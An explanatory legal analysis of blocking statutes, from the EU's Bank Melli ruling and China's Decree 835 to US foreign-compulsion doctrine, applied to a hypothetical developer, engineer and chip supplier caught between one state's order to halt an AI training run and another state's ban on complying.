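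The EU's Court of Justice answered the Hamburg court's questions in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (C-124/20) in December 2021. It held that the ban on compliance applies even if no American official has ordered the company to comply. A company may normally cancel a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was complying with a listed law, the company must prove that it had another reason, so that the customer doesn't have to prove the company's motive.

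The Court also held that a national court can annul the cancellation only if this would not have disproportionate effects on the company. The national court has to weigh the statute's aims against the likelihood and size of the company's losses if it had to keep the customer. It should also consider whether the company applied for a permit to comply with the foreign law, which Telekom had not done.

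If State C copied these rules, a developer that stopped its run the day after State A's halt law took effect would have to prove some other motive, such as a failed safety test. The remedy would be less useful than it was for Bank Melli, because it is harder for a court to make 300 people finish training a model than to make a telephone company keep a line open.

### How often governments enforce these laws

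Governments rarely punish anyone under a blocking statute, as far as the public record shows. In 2007 Austria opened proceedings against the bank BAWAG, which had closed the accounts of about 100 Cubans before its sale to an American investment fund. Austria dropped the case after the bank got American permission to take the customers back. The Bank Melli case was a private lawsuit rather than an enforcement action by a government.

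In 2020 the Commission also allowed Clearstream, a German company that holds securities for investors, to comply with American sanctions against an Iranian-owned investor in Germany. The EU's General Court upheld this permission in 2023, even though the Commission had not heard from the investor before granting it.

Many companies left Iran in 2018 despite the statute. The French oil company Total gave up a large gas project, and SWIFT, the Belgian payments network, disconnected several Iranian banks. The companies that left apparently feared the United States more than their own governments. The statute may still have had some effect despite the lack of prosecutions, since a company that quietly kept an Iranian customer had no reason to announce it. But it failed to protect the largest projects.

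### China's Decree 835

China's Decree 835 gives officials far more ways to punish compliance. It also claims jurisdiction over conduct with an "appropriate connection" to China. The decree is dated 7 April 2026, but the government published it on 13 April. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) reports that it took effect on publication, while White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* gives 7 April as the effective date.

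The process starts with identification, in which the Justice Ministry and other departments decide under Article 6 whether a foreign measure is improper. They consider whether it violates international law, whether the conduct has an appropriate connection with the foreign state, whether the measure harms China or its citizens, and any "other factors". The law firm Reed Smith points out that this last item gives officials a lot of discretion. Anyone may suggest a measure for review, and the ministry may choose whether to announce its finding.

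Article 6 then forbids anyone to carry out improper foreign measures or help do so. In Sinocism's translation, this sentence doesn't say that the ban begins only with an announcement, but the Global Law Office lawyers writing for CTILS treat the announcement as the starting point. That seems the fairer reading, because a company can't otherwise know which laws it is forbidden to obey.

A company that complies after the announcement doesn't immediately face an official penalty. Under Article 13, officials can call it in for an interview, tell it to correct its conduct, or issue a prohibition order requiring one named organisation or person to stop complying. Penalties for violating the order can include fines, exclusion from government contracts, and limits on trade, data transfers and travel.

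The malicious entity list is for foreigners who promote an improper measure or take part in carrying it out. Officials can freeze a listed company's property in China, deny visas to its staff and stop it from trading with China. They can do the same to organisations the company controls or helps run. Global Law Office expects the list to include mainly politicians, think tanks and scholars, and generally not businesses. But the wording covers businesses, so a chip designer that cut off a Chinese data centre on another government's orders couldn't rely on that prediction.

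Chinese citizens and organisations can also sue anyone whose compliance harmed them. Another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs, thinks this right to damages may matter most to foreign companies, because it depends on compliance, not on the company's location, so even a company with no operations in China could be sued. Such suits are still rare. White & Case knows of one publicly reported case under a similar right in China's 2021 law against foreign sanctions.

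The exemptions are narrower than the ban. Chinese citizens and organisations may apply for permission to comply with a foreign measure in special circumstances and within a limited scope, but Article 6 gives foreign companies no such right. A foreign company on the malicious entity list can ask for relief after correcting its conduct, and its business partners can apply to keep dealing with it.

China first used these powers against the EU. In May, the Justice Ministry objected to an EU investigation of Nuctech, which makes security scanners, according to Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026). On 19 August, it objected to an EU investigation of the online retailer JD.com's planned purchase of a German company. Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026) reports that the ministry complained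 that EU officials had demanded extensive and unnecessary information located in China. If State C had a similar law, it could object in the same way to a demand from State A for the data centre's logs, even before State A tried to stop the run.

### The order on five refineries

China's Commerce Ministry issued the country's first blocking order on 2 May 2026, after the United States put five Chinese refining companies on its SDN list for allegedly buying Iranian oil. The order forbade anyone to recognise, enforce or comply with those sanctions.

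The order relied on the ministry's older blocking rules, which China Justice Observer's *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021) reproduces in English. They cover foreign laws that interfere with Chinese companies' trade with third countries, in this case Iran. Under Decree 835, the older rules apply first in such cases. A halt law aimed at a data centre in China would not interfere with that kind of trade, so it would more likely fall under the decree.

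Chinese companies that refuse business with the refineries because of the sanctions can face fines and lawsuits. CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions* (2026) explains that they can apply for an exemption, which the ministry decides on within 30 days. Ending a contract that has become impossible to perform doesn't normally break the order. In this reading, the ministry is mainly targeting companies that refuse business they could still have done.

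The United States continued to impose sanctions despite the order. Nine days later it sanctioned another 12 companies and people over sales of Iranian oil to China, as Bloomberg Law's *US Sanctions More Entities, Individuals Over Iran Oil Sales* (2026) reported. In August, Hindustan Times' *This sprawling Chinese refinery is bankrolling Tehran* (2026) described continuing American accusations against Hengli, one of the five refineries, which denies trading with Iran. Whether the order kept banks and shippers working with the refineries is unclear, because a bank that wants to drop a refinery can cite credit risk as the reason. No fine or damages award under the order appears to be public.

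### What an American court would do

A blocking statute can't directly bind a court in the state whose law it blocks. If State A's courts follow American practice, they would consider the developer's objection that State C forbids it to comply, but they might not excuse the noncompliance.

In *Aérospatiale* (1987), people injured in a plane crash in Iowa demanded documents from two French state-owned manufacturers. A French law made it a crime to provide such information for foreign lawsuits. The US Supreme Court held that American judges could order the companies to produce the documents anyway, though they should consider France's interests, how important the documents are and whether the same information is available elsewhere. American judges have often ordered production since then, partly because France almost never prosecutes anyone under the law. In the best-known conviction, a lawyer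 was fined €10,000. Courts would give State C's statute more weight if State C had punished people under it.

A genuine foreign ban on disclosure can still reduce the penalty for disobeying a court's order to produce records. In a 1958 case, a Swiss company could not produce all of its bank's records without breaking Swiss law. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial judge could order production but should not have dismissed the company's whole claim, because the company had made extensive efforts to comply and had not acted in bad faith.

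State C's blocking statute would also create the "true conflict" between two countries' laws that was missing in *Hartford Fire*. The Chinese vitamin C makers eventually won on this point in 2021, when an appeals court found that Chinese law had required them to fix prices and dismissed the case out of respect for China's interests. But that was a private lawsuit, and the US Justice Department argues that when the government brings a case, it has already weighed the foreign interests and judges should not second-guess it.

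The developer's other defence is foreign sovereign compulsion, which excuses conduct that a foreign government forced on the defendant. In 1970 a US federal judge accepted this defence from oil companies that had refused to supply a customer because Venezuela had forbidden the sales. Approval or encouragement from the foreign government is not enough. Under the Restatement (Fourth), an American court may excuse a violation or reduce the punishment if the person faced severe sanctions abroad and had tried in good faith to avoid the conflict.

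A blocking statute may not count as compulsion. It forbids the developer to stop training *because of* State A's law, but usually doesn't require it to train, so the developer could stop for other reasons. In 2001 a federal judge rejected a compulsion defence from a chemical company accused of selling to Cuba through Canada and Britain, although both countries had laws against obeying the American embargo. A direct order from State C to finish the training run would give the developer a better argument, unless it had asked for the order or moved to State C to get one.

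### The company's choice

Suppose State C forbids companies to obey State A's halt law. If the company stops the run, it loses $600 million in profit and faces an expected $50 million in fines and damages claims in State C, allowing for the chance that nobody enforces them. If it continues, it has a 60% chance of losing the $2 billion of property it still owns in State A.

0.6 × $2 billion = $1.2 billion

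Stopping costs $650 million and continuing costs $1.2 billion, so the company stops. It would also have stopped without the blocking statute, which only makes stopping more expensive. If the company had already moved most of its property out of State A, reducing its expected loss there to $200 million, it would continue with or without the statute. With these figures, the statute changes the decision only if the expected loss in State A is between $600 million and $650 million.

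State C could widen that range by setting much higher penalties. Its expected penalty would have to exceed $600 million to keep the run going against a $1.2 billion threat. But developers would then hesitate to come to State C, since they could never safely leave a project once another government objected to it.

Compensation from State C for the company's losses in State A would be more effective. China's 2021 rules allow the government to support people who suffer major losses by obeying a blocking order. If State C covered $800 million of the expected loss, the company would have only $400 million at stake in State A and would continue. This would be expensive for State C, and it wouldn't protect the 30 employees in State A from arrest.

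The company should therefore move those 30 people out of the project or out of State A before it decides to continue. If it wants to stop, it should apply to State C for a permit and keep records of any independent reason for stopping. If it wants to continue, it should ask State A for an exemption, even if refusal is likely. Squire Patton Boggs recommends a similar application to American officials for companies facing a claim under Decree 835, because applying shows that the company tried to perform its contract. In State A, the application might also help show good faith.

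### The engineer's choice

An engineer in the data centre is one of the 90 nationals of State A who work abroad. If State C copies the EU's statute, the ban on compliance also covers her, because the EU's version applies to anyone doing professional work in the EU.

The engineer can probably resign. Punishing her for leaving could amount to forced labour, which the nearly universally ratified Forced Labour Convention of 1930 prohibits. State C can more easily punish her for decisions she makes on the company's behalf, such as ordering the run to stop. A cautious engineer would therefore resign without intervening in the run and leave the decision about it to her employer.

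Because she can resign, however, she will find it hard to convince a court in State A that State C forced her to keep working. She would have a strong excuse for the work if State C stopped her from leaving the country or threatened her with prison for quitting. American agencies warned on 30 November 2026 that Chinese decrees, including Decree 835, could expose companies' employees and their families to exit bans, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms* (2026). China's commerce ministry rejected the warning the next day.

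### The chip supplier's choice

The chip designer in State A has the easiest decision and will almost certainly obey State A. State A orders it to send no spare parts or software updates to the data centre, and can act against its managers, factory contracts and bank accounts if it disobeys. State C can sue or fine the designer, but can collect only from property in State C or in a country that enforces State C's judgments.

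The answer could change if State C were a very large customer. A listing like the one in Decree 835 could end all the designer's sales there, which would give the designer reason to lobby State A for an exemption. Disobeying State A would still be risky, because foreign sovereign compulsion is a poor defence for something a company does in its own country.

If the designer has a subsidiary in State C that repairs the chips, State C's statute has more effect. A court there could order the subsidiary to continue the repairs, or appoint someone else to run it, as the French courts did at Fruehauf-France. The same applies if a cloud company's local subsidiary runs the data centre. In both cases State A would have to act through people whom State C can command, so the blocking statute could keep the machines running.

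A blocking statute therefore protects a project best when its staff, equipment and operating companies are all in the host state and the developer has little to lose elsewhere. Even then, the subsidiary can repair the chips only until its spare parts run out, and it can't write the updates its parent refuses to send.
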